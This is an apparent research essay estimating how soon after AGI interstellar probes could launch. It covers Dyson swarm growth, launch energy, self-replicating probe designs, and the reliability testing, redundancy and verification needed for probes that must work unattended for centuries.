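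A heat limit would barely delay the smallest swarm but would greatly delay the larger ones. Even if only a tenth of the power did useful work and the machines had to stay at 1,000 K, the smallest swarm would be running within about 29 years. The 1% swarm would take centuries or more, and the complete swarm would take longer than recorded history. If made of foil, the smallest swarm would need material from only one asteroid about 11 km across.

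A much smaller swarm could power the Earth. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes one built from Mars that could do this about fifty years after the first spacecraft, including four years of setup. The rebuilt Mercury equation reaches humanity's present energy use in about 11 years (own calculation). It is faster mostly because it starts with a working mine. The Mars plan relied on a large spacecraft landing there in 2024, and none did.

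### What the 31 years leave out

The 2013 calculation starts with a square kilometre of solar panels, a mine and a mass driver already running on Mercury, so it leaves out the time needed to develop them. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mining operation there with today's technology, at great cost, and they describe their plan as an automated version of that. Epoch AI's complaint applies here too, because nobody has estimated how long AIs would need to design the machines for the automated version.

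Armstrong guessed in 2018 that the whole world could set up the starting array in about 15 years if it wanted to. His guess covers the panels but not a self-replicating factory. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) says that fully robotic, independent factories are beyond current ability and may come only in the very distant future, from a civilisation that already has a Dyson sphere. Until then, astronauts would have to guide and watch the machines, and the first colony might need expensive equipment from Earth. AGI would weaken this objection, since much of the astronauts' work is cognitive.

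If developing the machines took five years after AGI and building the first factory took another five, the smallest swarm in the table would be complete 39 years after AGI with five-year cycles, or about 18 years after with one-year cycles (own calculation). With one-year cycles, the ten years of preparation would take longer than the growth. Shorter cycles therefore make the steps that the 2013 paper leaves out a larger share of the total time.

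A swarm also needs constant upkeep. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes the astronomer Brian Lacki's work on untended swarms. The planets' gravity and the pressure of sunlight slowly disturb the orbits until collectors collide, and fragments from each collision destroy more collectors. In our solar system, Jupiter alone would wreck an abandoned swarm within several hundred thousand years.

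That is too slow to matter for a forecast, but a loss of control during construction could be much quicker. Lacki roughly estimates the time between collisions as the orbital period divided by the share of the sky the swarm covers. At Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, a swarm with fully disordered orbits would have a collision time of about 24,000 years at 0.001% coverage, 24 years at 1%, and three months when complete (own calculation). The builders of a complete swarm would have to steer every collector reliably from the start. They would also have to make replacements from old collectors, because Mercury would be gone.

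Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody objects, but people on Earth would have good reason to, because a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would block the sunlight that plants need. Keeping the Earth lit would mean leaving open a band of less than 1% of the sphere (own calculation), but every collector in an ordinary orbit around the Sun crosses that band twice on each circuit. Only hovering foils could stay out of it. The builders of a complete swarm of the 2013 kind would therefore need the consent of everyone who lives on Earth, or the power to proceed without it.

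## What the first interstellar launch needs

A first interstellar launch needs only a tiny fraction of the power that a Dyson swarm would collect. The least energy a launcher can supply is the craft's energy of motion. For a craft of mass m at speed v it is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The table assumes a launcher that wastes nothing. The last column gives the time in which humanity now uses the same amount of energy, at about 20 TW, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year (own calculation).

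| Craft | Speed | Energy of motion | Equivalent in today's world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 20% of light speed | 1.9 × 10¹² J | a tenth of a second |
| 1 tonne | 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 6 hours |
| 500 tonnes | 10% | 2.3 × 10²⁰ J | 4 months |
| 500 tonnes | 50% | 7 × 10²¹ J | 11 years |

Real launchers waste most of their energy. At 10% efficiency, launching the last craft within a year would take about 2,200 TW, or 110 times what humanity uses now. Energy production would have to double about seven times to reach that level, if all of it went to the launch. With a slow start and then one doubling a year, that would take 11 years after robots can replace workers. In space, the rebuilt Mercury equation implies that the swarm would reach 2,200 TW about 16 years after mining begins, when it would be catching about one part in 57 billion of the Sun's light (all own calculations).

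### The smallest launch that would count

Chemical rockets would not work. Reaching Proxima Centauri in 50 years requires about 8.5% of light speed, and for a hydrogen-oxygen rocket to reach that speed, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass would have to be a number with more than 2,400 digits (own calculation). In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, the astronomer Coryn Bailer-Jones (2026) considers the two most promising methods to be a fusion rocket and a very light reflective sail pushed from home by a laser.

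A sail needs less energy than the alternatives. Accelerating a 10-gram sail to 8.5% of light speed takes about 11 gigawatt-hours of laser light, which is as much energy as the world uses in two seconds. The difficulty is delivering that energy fast enough. Today's strongest long-duration lasers deliver about a megawatt, so one of them would have to shine for well over a year, and the sail would be out of range long before then. At 1% of light speed it would already be 45 AU away, where the beam from a 10-metre telescope would be many hundreds of kilometres wide and the sail only a few metres.

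So the launcher has to finish accelerating the sail within minutes. A 100-gigawatt laser would take about six and a half minutes, and Bailer-Jones calculates that even then the beam has to come from an array of telescopes about a kilometre across. The sail would accelerate at nearly 7,000 times Earth's gravity. The light on a 10-square-metre sail would be seven million times as intense as sunlight on Earth, and absorbing one part in 100,000 of it would heat the sail to about 970 K (own calculation). According to the review *Photonic Lightsails* (2025), the material must at once weigh almost nothing, reflect nearly all the light, shed its heat and stay steady in the beam. No existing material meets all these requirements.

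Shielding the payload and powering its transmitter are also problems. Simulations suggest that a centimetre of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest dust grains at these speeds, but one gram of graphite at that thickness covers less than half a square centimetre. Sending data home is harder still. From Proxima, a 10-watt laser with a one-metre transmitter would deliver about two photons a second to a 10-metre telescope, but the lightest long-lived power sources weigh many grams and yield less than a thousandth of a watt. At a thousandth of a watt, the same telescope would catch about one photon every hour and a half (own calculation).

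What the first launch needs depends on whether the craft must send data back. If any craft on course for a star counts, the minimum is a 100-gigawatt laser, a kilometre of optics and a sail material that doesn't yet exist. All of it could be built on Earth, and the laser and optics could operate from the ground.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg count as targets all the galaxies that a probe can still reach before the expansion of the universe carries them away. They get to their six hours of the Sun's output in five steps:

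1. The replicator, meaning the part that lands and copies itself, weighs 30 grams.
2. It travels at 80% of light speed and brakes with a fusion rocket. Rocket, fuel and replicator together weigh about 15 tonnes.
3. At that speed about 760 million galaxies are within reach. Two probes go to each, in case dust destroys one, which makes 1.52 billion probes.
4. Each probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules of motion, more than humanity uses in a year. Together they need 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules.
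5. The swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable power, and the launchers pass on half of that. The launchers would be coilguns, which are long rows of electromagnets that speed up a projectile without touching it.

The Sun emits the required energy in six hours, the longest time for any of four versions of the launch. Probes that travel at half the speed of light and brake with fission rockets would need 30 minutes of the Sun's output, and probes that travel at 99% of light speed and brake with antimatter rockets would need about two hours and 20 minutes. Probes without braking rockets, which the expansion of the universe would slow down, would need 24 minutes.

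All these figures rise in proportion to the replicator's weight. If it weighs 500 tonnes, the six hours become 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg justify 30 grams by comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and grow into oaks that produce more acorns. But an acorn needs soil, air and water, and an oak doesn't refine uranium or make chips. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the replicator would face harsher surroundings, but reply that it would have technology that nature lacks. Their argument makes a 30-gram replicator conceivable, but doesn't show how to build one or when that could happen.

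The dust assumption is just as fragile. The design assumes that each probe exposes only one square centimetre to dust while it coasts. At the density of water, 15 tonnes would then form a rod 150 km long. A cross-section of 100 square centimetres would shorten the rod to a more manageable 1.5 km, but by the same formula, tens of trillions of probes would have to set out for one to reach the furthest galaxies (own calculation). Armstrong and Sandberg call their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable part of the design. Sandberg told the interviewer Luke Muehlhauser that critics should look for basic limits on efficiency or on how small a payload can be. On dust, he mentioned an unpublished, informal analysis suggesting that shields built atom by atom would be more than enough for travel between stars.

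Beren, a blogger who describes himself as not a physicist, makes much heavier assumptions. His probes carry 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload, and he assumes 100 to 1,000 of them per galaxy. A trillion 50-tonne probes at 90% of light speed, with Armstrong and Sandberg's losses, would use about three years of the Sun's output (own calculation), compared with six hours. That would still be a small amount of energy for a civilisation with a complete swarm, so the energy supply would be sufficient even with very large errors in the assumptions. Errors matter more for the launcher, because a coilgun that reached 80% of light speed at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would be about 41 AU long, longer than the distance from the Sun to Neptune (own calculation).

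### A probe that builds its successor

Armstrong and Sandberg took their upper limit of 500 tonnes from the most detailed design for a self-replicating probe, Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). Freitas started from Daedalus, a 1970s British Interplanetary Society plan for a fusion rocket that would fly past Barnard's Star, six light-years away. He enlarged it so that it could stop there and build a copy of itself.

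| Stage | Mass | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fuelled ship accelerates to 12% of light speed | 10.7 million tonnes at the start | 4 years |
| Coasting | | 43 years |
| Rest of the ship turns round and brakes | 107,000 tonnes at the start | 4 years |
| "Seed" lands on a moon of a giant planet and grows into a factory | from 443 tonnes to 346,000 tonnes | 500 years |
| Factory builds and fuels a new ship | 10.7 million tonnes | 500 years |

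The seed has machines for mining, refining, making parts and assembling them, and the full factory has thirteen kinds of robot. Floating factories would collect the helium-3 and deuterium fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere. Building the full factory first takes a long time, but it is faster overall because the seed alone would need 390,000 years to build a ship.

Freitas's design was almost unworkable because the machines needed to make the factory's computer chips on schedule would have outweighed the whole seed. He solved this by having half of the chip-making equipment spend its first 267 years only copying itself. The design also depends heavily on rare metals. About two-thirds of the ore the factory digs is for molybdenum, and Freitas thought a ship built from more common elements could be ten times lighter or ten times quicker to copy.

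Freitas's estimate of a thousand years per copy uses 1980 productivity figures for refineries and workshops, improved about tenfold in places. It implies a factory that doubles in mass every 52 years. Binder calculates a doubling time of about one year for an automated economy. If every stage of Freitas's design sped up in proportion, a copy would take about 20 years (own calculation). That is optimistic for a small seed factory on an airless moon, since Binder's figure is for an entire economy with all its specialised suppliers.

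Freitas's figure of 443 tonnes is an informed guess. He scaled up the Daedalus parts list, estimated the factory's materials from what the United States consumed in the 1970s, and wrote that the ultimate feasibility of a ship that size was unknown. A NASA study of a self-replicating lunar factory, also from 1980, assumed a 100-tonne seed. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, one reason was that NASA could foresee landing that much on the Moon.

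### What nobody has shown yet

A probe that settles another system has to copy itself from local material, stop when it arrives, and do both without help from home. Replication without imported parts is the furthest from being demonstrated, followed by stopping and then autonomy.

The best near-term plan for a self-replicating probe falls well short of closure, the ability to make all of its own parts. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a craft of under 100 kg that would mine asteroids, print its own metal parts and copy about 70% of its mass. Its chips, solar cells and laser optics would have to come from Earth, because the machines that make them are heavy and hard to copy. The craft could multiply only until its stock of these parts ran out. It would also have to stay in the solar system, because it runs on sunlight and asteroids hold too little uranium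 for it to use nuclear power instead.

Inside the solar system, a factory that can make 70% of its own mass might be good enough, because Earth can supply the rest. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) argues that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, and recommends starting with a simpler system that improves with each generation while Earth sends the electronics. At another star, the seed would have to bring every part the factory couldn't make. For Freitas's factory, those parts would weigh about 104,000 tonnes at 70% closure, and even at 99.9% they would weigh 346 tonnes, almost as much as the seed itself (own calculation).

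Some researchers are more confident. *Self replicating probes in SETI* calls self-replication technology "under development and imminent", and reports a way to 3D-print the circuits of a neural network from materials like those in asteroids. But printing circuits is only one of a great many steps, and the self-copying machines built so far only assemble parts made by someone else. The only system known to make all of its own parts, including chips, is the industry of the whole Earth, and engineers still have to fit that ability into something a rocket can carry.

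Stopping has a firmer basis in physics, but nobody has stopped anything from a comparable speed. A rocket that both speeds up and brakes needs the square of the mass ratio it would need for either one alone, so a ratio of 100 becomes 10,000. Freitas's ship does both, and needs 10.7 million tonnes of ship for 1,000 tonnes of payload. With an outside launcher, the ship needs propellant only for braking, and the amount depends on its engine. Freitas allows 100 tonnes of ship per tonne of payload to brake from 12% of light speed. With the much better fusion engine that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, about four tonnes would be enough (own calculation).

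Even the poorer engine is far off. Daedalus was designed to ignite 250 fuel pellets a second for four years. The National Ignition Facility, the American laboratory that first got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers put in, managed one or two a day. Laser fusion has so far produced about one ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet that Daedalus needs.

A craft that could brake without fuel would not need a rocket to slow down. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) describes sails that a craft could turn towards the target star so that starlight slows it. Bailer-Jones expects sunlight to push future sails to hundreds of kilometres a second at most. Braking is the same process in reverse, so starlight would take only a percent or so off 25,000 km/s. A magnetic sail, a large superconducting loop whose field drags on the charged particles between the stars, is more promising. Sandberg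 cited a result that such a sail could slow a craft from 99% of light speed in about two centuries, which is soon enough for a voyage between galaxies but too slow for a trip to Proxima. The sail would also be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, so a gram-scale craft could not carry one.

Until recently, autonomy looked like the worst problem, because a craft at Proxima would wait eight and a half years for a reply from Earth. Borgue and Hein identified immature AI as the most prominent limit on their design, which they kept small enough for people on Earth to manage. AGI would by definition remove most of that limit, though a craft would still need physical skills such as mining and repair. Navigation is partly proven. A craft can find its position from the apparent shifts of nearby stars or from the regular pulses of spinning neutron stars, and Chinese experiments in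 Earth orbit have used the pulses to fix a position to within a few tens of kilometres.

The weight of the computer is less settled. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) estimated that a probe with the computing power of a human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes in 2050, mostly solar cells and radiators for a 100-megawatt computer. If an AGI could instead run on a single H100, as in Epoch AI's example, it would draw about 700 watts, and by Hein's ratios the solar cells and the radiators would each weigh less than a kilogram (own calculation). Whether the probe would still work after decades in flight and centuries of building is a separate question.

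This ranking describes the situation today, and the demonstrations could happen in a different order. Engineers can test replication on an asteroid, and an industrial explosion would give them many reasons to try. A full test of stopping needs a craft already moving at several percent of light speed, so it has to wait for a launcher.

### The likely order of events

A first launch needs none of the three missing abilities, because a flyby probe doesn't stop or copy itself and needs only enough autonomy to steer and point its instruments. Bailer-Jones expects earlier missions to the outer solar system and nearby interstellar space to test propulsion, communication and navigation.

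The table shows the sequence from there. The energy column shows how many times today's world energy output would have to double. The figures for everything after the flyby are based on a speed of 12% of light speed, an outside launcher that is 10% efficient, and 4 to 100 tonnes of craft for each tonne of payload, to cover the two braking engines. The stopping probe carries 10 tonnes of payload and the replicating probe 500 tonnes, each launched within a year. "Mass launches" means 1,000 replicating probes in ten years (own calculation).

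| Event | What has to work first | Doublings of energy output | Large-scale industry in space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyby | 100-gigawatt laser, kilometre-wide optics, a sail that survives the beam | none | no |
| Stopping probe | fusion engine or magnetic sail, and a launcher for heavy craft | none to about three | probably |
| Replicating probe | all of that, plus closed replication and full autonomy | four to nine | yes for a heavy seed, perhaps not for a tiny one |
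| Mass launches | the same, with factories for probes and launchers | eleven to sixteen | yes |

A stopping probe probably needs industry in space, even though its energy demand is modest. A Daedalus-type fusion rocket would burn about 30,000 tonnes of helium-3, which is very scarce on Earth, so someone would have to mine the Moon or a giant planet for it. An external launcher avoids the need for this fuel but has to push a heavy craft over a long distance. A coilgun that accelerated the craft to 12% of light speed at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would be 67 million km long, nearly half the distance from the Earth to the Sun (own calculation).

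The replicating probe has the widest range of requirements because nobody knows how much a seed must weigh. If Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator and fusion engine both existed, a craft of about 125 grams could brake to a stop from 12% of light speed, and launching it at 10% efficiency would take less than a minute of today's world energy use (own calculation). With Freitas's seed, the same launch could take the entire output of an economy that produced 500 times as much energy as ours.

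Lighter probes have a drawback, because Epoch AI's definition requires a probe to launch its copies onward too. Freitas's ship carries its own engines, so it only needs to build another ship, although each one needs ten million tonnes of fuel. A probe launched by a laser beam or a coilgun would have to build a laser or a coilgun at its destination. Even a tiny seed would then have to build much of the industry that launched it, so the second generation could still take a long time to depart.

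Mass launches as large as those in the table have to wait for industry in space, whatever the seed weighs. At eleven doublings the launchers would use about 40,000 TW, and running them on the ground would produce far too much waste heat. Even at sixteen doublings, collectors that turned a third of the light into power would need less than a hundred-millionth of the Sun's output.

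## Proving that a probe will work for centuries unattended

Every craft in that sequence has to keep working where nobody can reach it. Even the trip to Proxima Centauri takes decades at 10% of light speed, and a replicating probe has to do its hardest work after it arrives. Before committing a launcher, builders will want evidence that the craft can last that long. Gathering that evidence may be the step AI can shorten least, because so much of it is waiting. Builders can save time only by testing more units at once, making the tests harsher than the flight, or accepting weaker evidence.

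### How many units to test

A device's reliability is the probability that it does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Its failure rate is the chance, per unit of time, that a device still working will fail. If the failure rate stays constant at λ per year, the reliability over t years is

R = e^(−λt)

and the mean time between failures is 1/λ.

The simplest way to demonstrate reliability is to test many units and see none fail. If each unit has a probability R of passing, all n pass with probability Rⁿ. Builders who want confidence C choose n so that a design with reliability R or worse would pass no more than 1 − C of the time. This gives

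n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Jose (2023), in *Deriving the Success Run Theorem*, gives an example in which testing 22 units without a failure shows 90% reliability with 90% confidence. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 units, and each has to run without failure for the full length of the mission.

A probe might need a 90% chance of surviving for 100 years. If its failure rate λ is constant, λ can be at most about 0.00105 a year, which is a mean time between failures of about 950 years. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about three times that much testing without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The total is about 2,850 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year. If the failure rate really is constant, testing 2,850 units for one year is as good as testing 29 units for a century (own calculation).

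A probe that only just met the standard would fail this test 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a mean time between failures of about 27,000 years, which is 28 times better than the standard. A single failure during the test raises the required testing to about 4,500 unit-years (own calculation). Builders therefore have to make the probe far more reliable than it needs to be, or plan for repeated tests.

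They could test fewer units if they already had good reason to trust the design. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) derives a version of the rule for someone who initially considers every reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely, but that assumption saves just one unit. Confidence gained from detailed AI simulations could save many more, but the result would then depend on the accuracy of the simulations.

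### Why 2,850 units for one year are not enough

Most machines wear out, so the failure rate rises with age. Engineers often describe this with the Weibull distribution:

R = e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η sets the typical lifetime and β sets how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant if β is 1, proportional to age if β is 2, and proportional to the square of age if β is 3. The table shows roughly how many units have to pass the test to demonstrate 90% survival over a century with 95% confidence (own calculation).

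| Length of test | Constant failure rate (β = 1) | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,850 | 285,000 | 28 million |
| 10 years | 285 | 2,850 | 28,000 |
| 50 years | 57 | 114 | 228 |
| 100 years | 29 | 29 | 29 |

If β is 3, a design that would lose half its units within nine years could still have a 5% chance of getting 2,850 units through a one-year test without a failure (own calculation). A test with no failures can't reveal β. CRGRAPH's *Life Time Tests* (2025), a guide for engineers, warns that β has to be assumed, and that such a test doesn't show the actual lifetime or what would have caused the first failure. It recommends testing fewer units for longer, and running early prototypes until they break.

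Radiation damage also builds up over the flight, and a one-year test gives each chip only one year's dose. Engineers can deliver a century's dose in days with a particle beam, but some transistors degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly.

Testing more units does not expose a fault that all of them share. If the probe's clock counted tenths of a second in a 32-bit memory cell, it would reach its maximum value after 13.6 years (own calculation). All 2,850 units would pass a one-year test, and every probe would later fail on the same day. The zero-failure rule assumes that units fail independently, which is not true of copies of one design running the same software.

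### Heating parts to age them faster

Accelerated life testing exposes units to harsher conditions than they will meet in use, such as more heat, voltage or vibration, and then calculates how long they would have lasted normally. For heat, the usual formula is the Arrhenius equation, which gives the factor by which a hot test speeds up ageing:

factor = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are the two temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.6 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up the process that causes the failure.

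The chip maker Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. At that value, running chips at 125°C ages them 77 times as fast as normal use at 55°C, and running them at 150°C ages them 258 times as fast. The standard test of 1,000 hours at 125°C therefore represents nearly nine years of use.

At an acceleration factor of 77, a chip undergoes a century of ageing in about 16 months. This would also solve the wear-out problem, because each unit would undergo the full century of ageing, and 29 units would be enough whatever the value of β (own calculation). This is the most promising way to shorten testing.

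If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, the test runs 77 times faster than normal aging, and 16 months of testing covers about a century. If the true value is 0.5, the factor falls to 22, the same test covers only 29 years, and covering a century would take about four and a half years (own calculation). To measure the activation energy, engineers have to make units fail at several temperatures, so a single accelerated test with no failures can't check the assumed value. *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* points out that zero-failure tests usually consist of a single accelerated test, so their designers have to assume the acceleration law.

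A hot test also misleads if it causes a different failure from the one in flight. Engineers typically justify extrapolating from hot tests to flight conditions with physical models, "correctly or incorrectly" (Escobar and Meeker, 2006, *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*). These models are especially hard to trust for an interstellar craft because it flies cold. The Arrhenius equation implies that six minutes at 125°C would stand in for a century at −50°C (own calculation), which is not credible. Some products even wear out sooner in the cold, such as plasma-filled bulbs (ReliaWiki, *Arrhenius Relationship*).

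AI could help by working out the physics of each kind of failure well enough to choose the right test. That would take more experiments, but most of them would be short.

### Voyager's 49 years

The best evidence that machines can last for decades in space comes from Voyager 1 and Voyager 2. NASA built them to work for five years, and both were still in contact with Earth after 49, according to Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol*, a Romanian report based on CNN's coverage.

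By the zero-failure rule, the two Voyagers' survival shows with 95% confidence only that such a craft has at least a 22% chance of lasting 49 years. At a constant failure rate, the lower bound for lasting a century is about 5%. The true figures could be much higher, but the Voyagers are a favorable sample because they are famous for having lasted. Pioneer 10 and 11, which left Earth a few years earlier, went silent after about 31 and 22 years. Together the four craft operated for about 150 years with two failures, or one failure every 76 years (own calculation). A probe with a 90% chance of lasting a century would need to average no more than one failure every 950 years.

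The Voyagers did not fly unattended either. On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Scientific American's *Voyager 1’s Immortal Interstellar Requiem* explains that engineers couldn't just find and correct the fault, because they could no longer see the memory contents of the computer that packages the data. The cause was a failed memory chip. No other part of the memory had room for all the code on that chip, so they split the code into pieces and stored them on the remaining chips. According to Space Daily's *Voyager 1 is still transmitting from more than 24 billion kilometres away*, they sent the first piece on 18 April 2024 and had confirmation two days later. Normal science operations resumed that June.

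Without that repair, Voyager 1's data would have ended after 46 years. Its engineers also keep it warm and powered, though both Voyagers lose about 4 watts a year as their plutonium decays. In September 2026, engineers swapped three of Voyager 1's devices for lower-power ones, all at the same moment so that the craft would stay warm enough (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*, 2026). Only two of its ten original instruments were still running, and without the swap engineers would have had to turn off another as early as summer 2027.

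The craft has handled some faults on its own. After a problem with its active thrusters in October 2026, it switched to the backups, and its signal returned after 48 hours without any help. But automatic protection can also cause trouble. In October 2024, a routine NASA command to turn on a heater set off the protection system, which caused antennas on Earth to lose the signal.

Voyager 1's data stopped again on 14 November 2026. The spacecraft was still sending its carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries the data, which suggests that a computer is at fault again. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the data had not resumed as of 27 November.

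Engineers made all these repairs by diagnosing the fault and sending new instructions, since nobody could touch the craft. That is encouraging for a probe with an AGI on board. KSL's *Voyager 1 stops communicating with Earth* describes engineers working from decades-old manuals and waiting 45 hours for each reply, whereas an AI on the craft could read the manuals and get each reply within seconds. However, the AI would need a working computer to run on, and the fault on Voyager 1 was in a computer.

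At 10% of light speed, a grain of dust would hit a probe with about three million times as much energy as at Voyager 1's speed (own calculation). The Voyager record is therefore not evidence of how well a probe would withstand such impacts.

### Spares, repairs and updates

If a probe carries three independent copies of a subsystem and needs only one, each copy needs just a 54% chance of lasting the century to give a 90% chance that at least one survives. This reduces the required testing from 2,850 unit-years to about 480 (own calculation).

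But spares help much less if one cause can disable them all. Suppose a part has a 10% chance of failing, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that also disables every spare, such as a software bug or a large dust grain. A second copy reduces the risk from 10% to 1.8%, and a third reduces it to 1.1%, but no number of further copies can bring it below 1% (own calculation). Spares of a different design help more, although builders then have to test each design.

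Repairing parts can keep a probe running longer than carrying spares. Suppose a probe has two pumps, either of which is enough to keep it running, and each breaks down about once every ten years. If the probe can fix a broken pump within a month, both will be broken at the same time only about once in 600 years. If repairs take a week, this will happen about once in 2,600 years, and the pair has a 96% chance of lasting a century. Showing that a pump lasts ten years on average takes only 30 unit-years of testing, such as running 30 pumps for a year (own calculations).

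With good repair, a one-year test can therefore replace a century-long one, provided that the probe can fix every kind of failure. The two pumps would also need about 20 repairs or replacements over the century, and the repair robots would need maintenance themselves. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) recounts that the designers of the Daedalus fusion ship took self-repair for granted. Hein was more careful and called the durability of an AI probe "hypothesized". Both had ships of hundreds of tonnes in mind. A gram-scale sail can't use this method because it has no room for a workshop.

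A probe's software can keep improving after launch. Voyager's engineers sent patches to both craft in 2023, according to Popular Science's *Voyager 1 is sending back bad data, but NASA is on it*. A probe that takes 42 years to reach Proxima could receive new instructions sent as late as 38 years after launch (own calculation). AIs on Earth would have decades to find bugs in the landing and mining software, so almost none of that work needs to delay the launch. The software that receives and installs updates does have to be tested before launch, since a fault there would be permanent. A bad update could also disable every probe that received it.

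Builders can start the slowest tests early by putting probe hardware on ordinary rockets. If they sent 300 test craft into deep space 13 years before the interstellar launcher was ready, the craft would accumulate 3,900 unit-years of exposure to real cold and radiation by launch day, without delaying the launch. That is more than enough if the failure rate is constant, but if it rises with the square of age, they would need about 13,000 craft (own calculation). Dust shields would still need separate laboratory tests.

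### Many cheap probes or one proven probe

Builders could also skip most of the proof and send more probes. Seven probes that each have a 30% chance of success give a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, if their failures are independent:

1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92

Even if each probe has only a 1% chance of success, sending 299 gives a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule.

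Demonstrating 30% survival over a century takes about 250 unit-years instead of 2,850. Sending seven probes uses seven times the launch energy, or a little under three more doublings of energy output (own calculation). A civilisation whose industry doubles every year could supply that energy within three years, possibly before it could finish testing one more reliable probe.

The weakest assumption is again that the probes fail independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some shared fault dooms every probe, and that otherwise each has a 37.5% chance of success, so that each still has a 30% chance overall. Seven probes then give a 77% chance that at least one succeeds, and adding more can never raise that above 80% (own calculation). Seven different designs would be better than seven copies, and launching in waves would also help because later probes could avoid the faults that appeared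 in earlier ones.

For flybys, sending many probes is the better plan, since a flyby probe that fails does little harm. A self-replicating probe that fails on the way does little harm either, but one that arrives and builds flawed copies could spread the flaw from star to star, where no one could correct it. Sending more self-replicating probes raises the chance of this as well as the chance that one succeeds.

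### Proving software and copies

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires, for every possible input. A proof covers the billionth year as well as the first, so this method avoids statistics. It used to be very slow. Researchers in Australia spent roughly 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system core with about 9,000 lines of code. AI should make verification much faster, because a computer can check each proof in minutes and no physical experiment is involved.

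A formal proof shows only that software meets its specification, and it assumes that the hardware works. Builders could specify exactly how programs should install updates, compare memory copies or switch to spare parts, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for an AGI's judgement in an unfamiliar star system. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a review of AI in space missions, lists the verification of autonomous decisions among the field's open problems.

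Accurate copying is easier to prove for information than for machinery. Suppose a probe's software and blueprints take up 10¹⁵ bits, about 125 terabytes, and radiation gives each bit a one-in-ten-million chance of flipping each day. The probe stores several copies, compares them daily and resets each bit to the majority value. The table shows how many wrong bits this process would miss in a century (own calculation).

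| Copies stored | Wrong bits per probe | Wrong bits across 100 billion probes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 million | 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 0.4 | 37 billion |
| 7 | 0.0000001 | 13,000 |
| 9 | 0.00000000000005 | 0.005 |

A hundred billion probes would be roughly one for every star in the Milky Way. Real error-correcting codes achieve the same protection with much less memory. A probe can also compute a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and build only from a file that passes the check. The remaining danger is a fault in the checking program itself, which is small enough to verify formally.

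Machinery has no equally good check. If each factory makes the next factory's measuring tools by copying its own, small errors can add up over the generations. Factories can avoid this by measuring against something that doesn't drift, such as the wavelength of light that a particular atom emits, but a subtly bad batch of chips could still pass inspection.

Self-replicating machines at least make their own test units. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of copies are sound requires testing 299 copies and finding no defects. If the number of machines doubles each generation, one machine produces 511 copies in nine generations. That takes four and a half years if a generation lasts six months, or nine months if it lasts one month (own calculation).

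These safeguards protect probes that are meant to stay the same. Centauri Dreams describes Hein and the novelist Stephen Baxter's idea for "philosopher" probes, which could rewrite any part of their own code and set their own goals. A checksum can't be used to distinguish a harmful rewrite from a useful one. One reader objected that nobody could prove such a probe unconditionally safe. Builders would have to decide which parts of the AI may change, and the more they allow to change, the less they could learn from tests on Earth about how it would behave centuries later.

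### How long testing would delay a launch

The delay depends mainly on the standard that builders choose or have imposed on them. Governments could add requirements, such as a monitoring system on each probe, and that system would also have to last. The table gives testing times for four standards, all with 95% confidence (own calculation).

| Standard | What builders must show | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
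| Loose | 30% survival over a century, assuming a constant failure rate, for flybys sent in numbers | up to 1 year |
| Moderate | 90% survival, inferred from heat tests, with one repeat if a fault turns up | 1.3 to 9 years |
| Strict | 90% survival, inferred from ten years in space with a failure rate that rises in proportion to age, and nine generations of sound copies; one repeat if a fault turns up | 10 to 20 years |
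| Full-length | 29 units survive the whole century | 100 years |

AI can shorten the moderate and strict tests mostly by making repeats less likely, through better designs and faster diagnosis of failures. It can do little to shorten the first run.

Testing a flyby probe for the full length of its flight makes no sense, because a probe launched when the test began would have reached its target or failed by the time the test ended. This argument is weaker for a replicating probe, since the point of testing it is to catch a dangerous fault before launch.

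Some of the testing can also overlap with other work. If test hardware is ready five years before the launcher, the loose standard adds nothing to the schedule, the moderate one adds up to four years, and the strict one adds five to 15 years.

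## Whether launching early would be worth it

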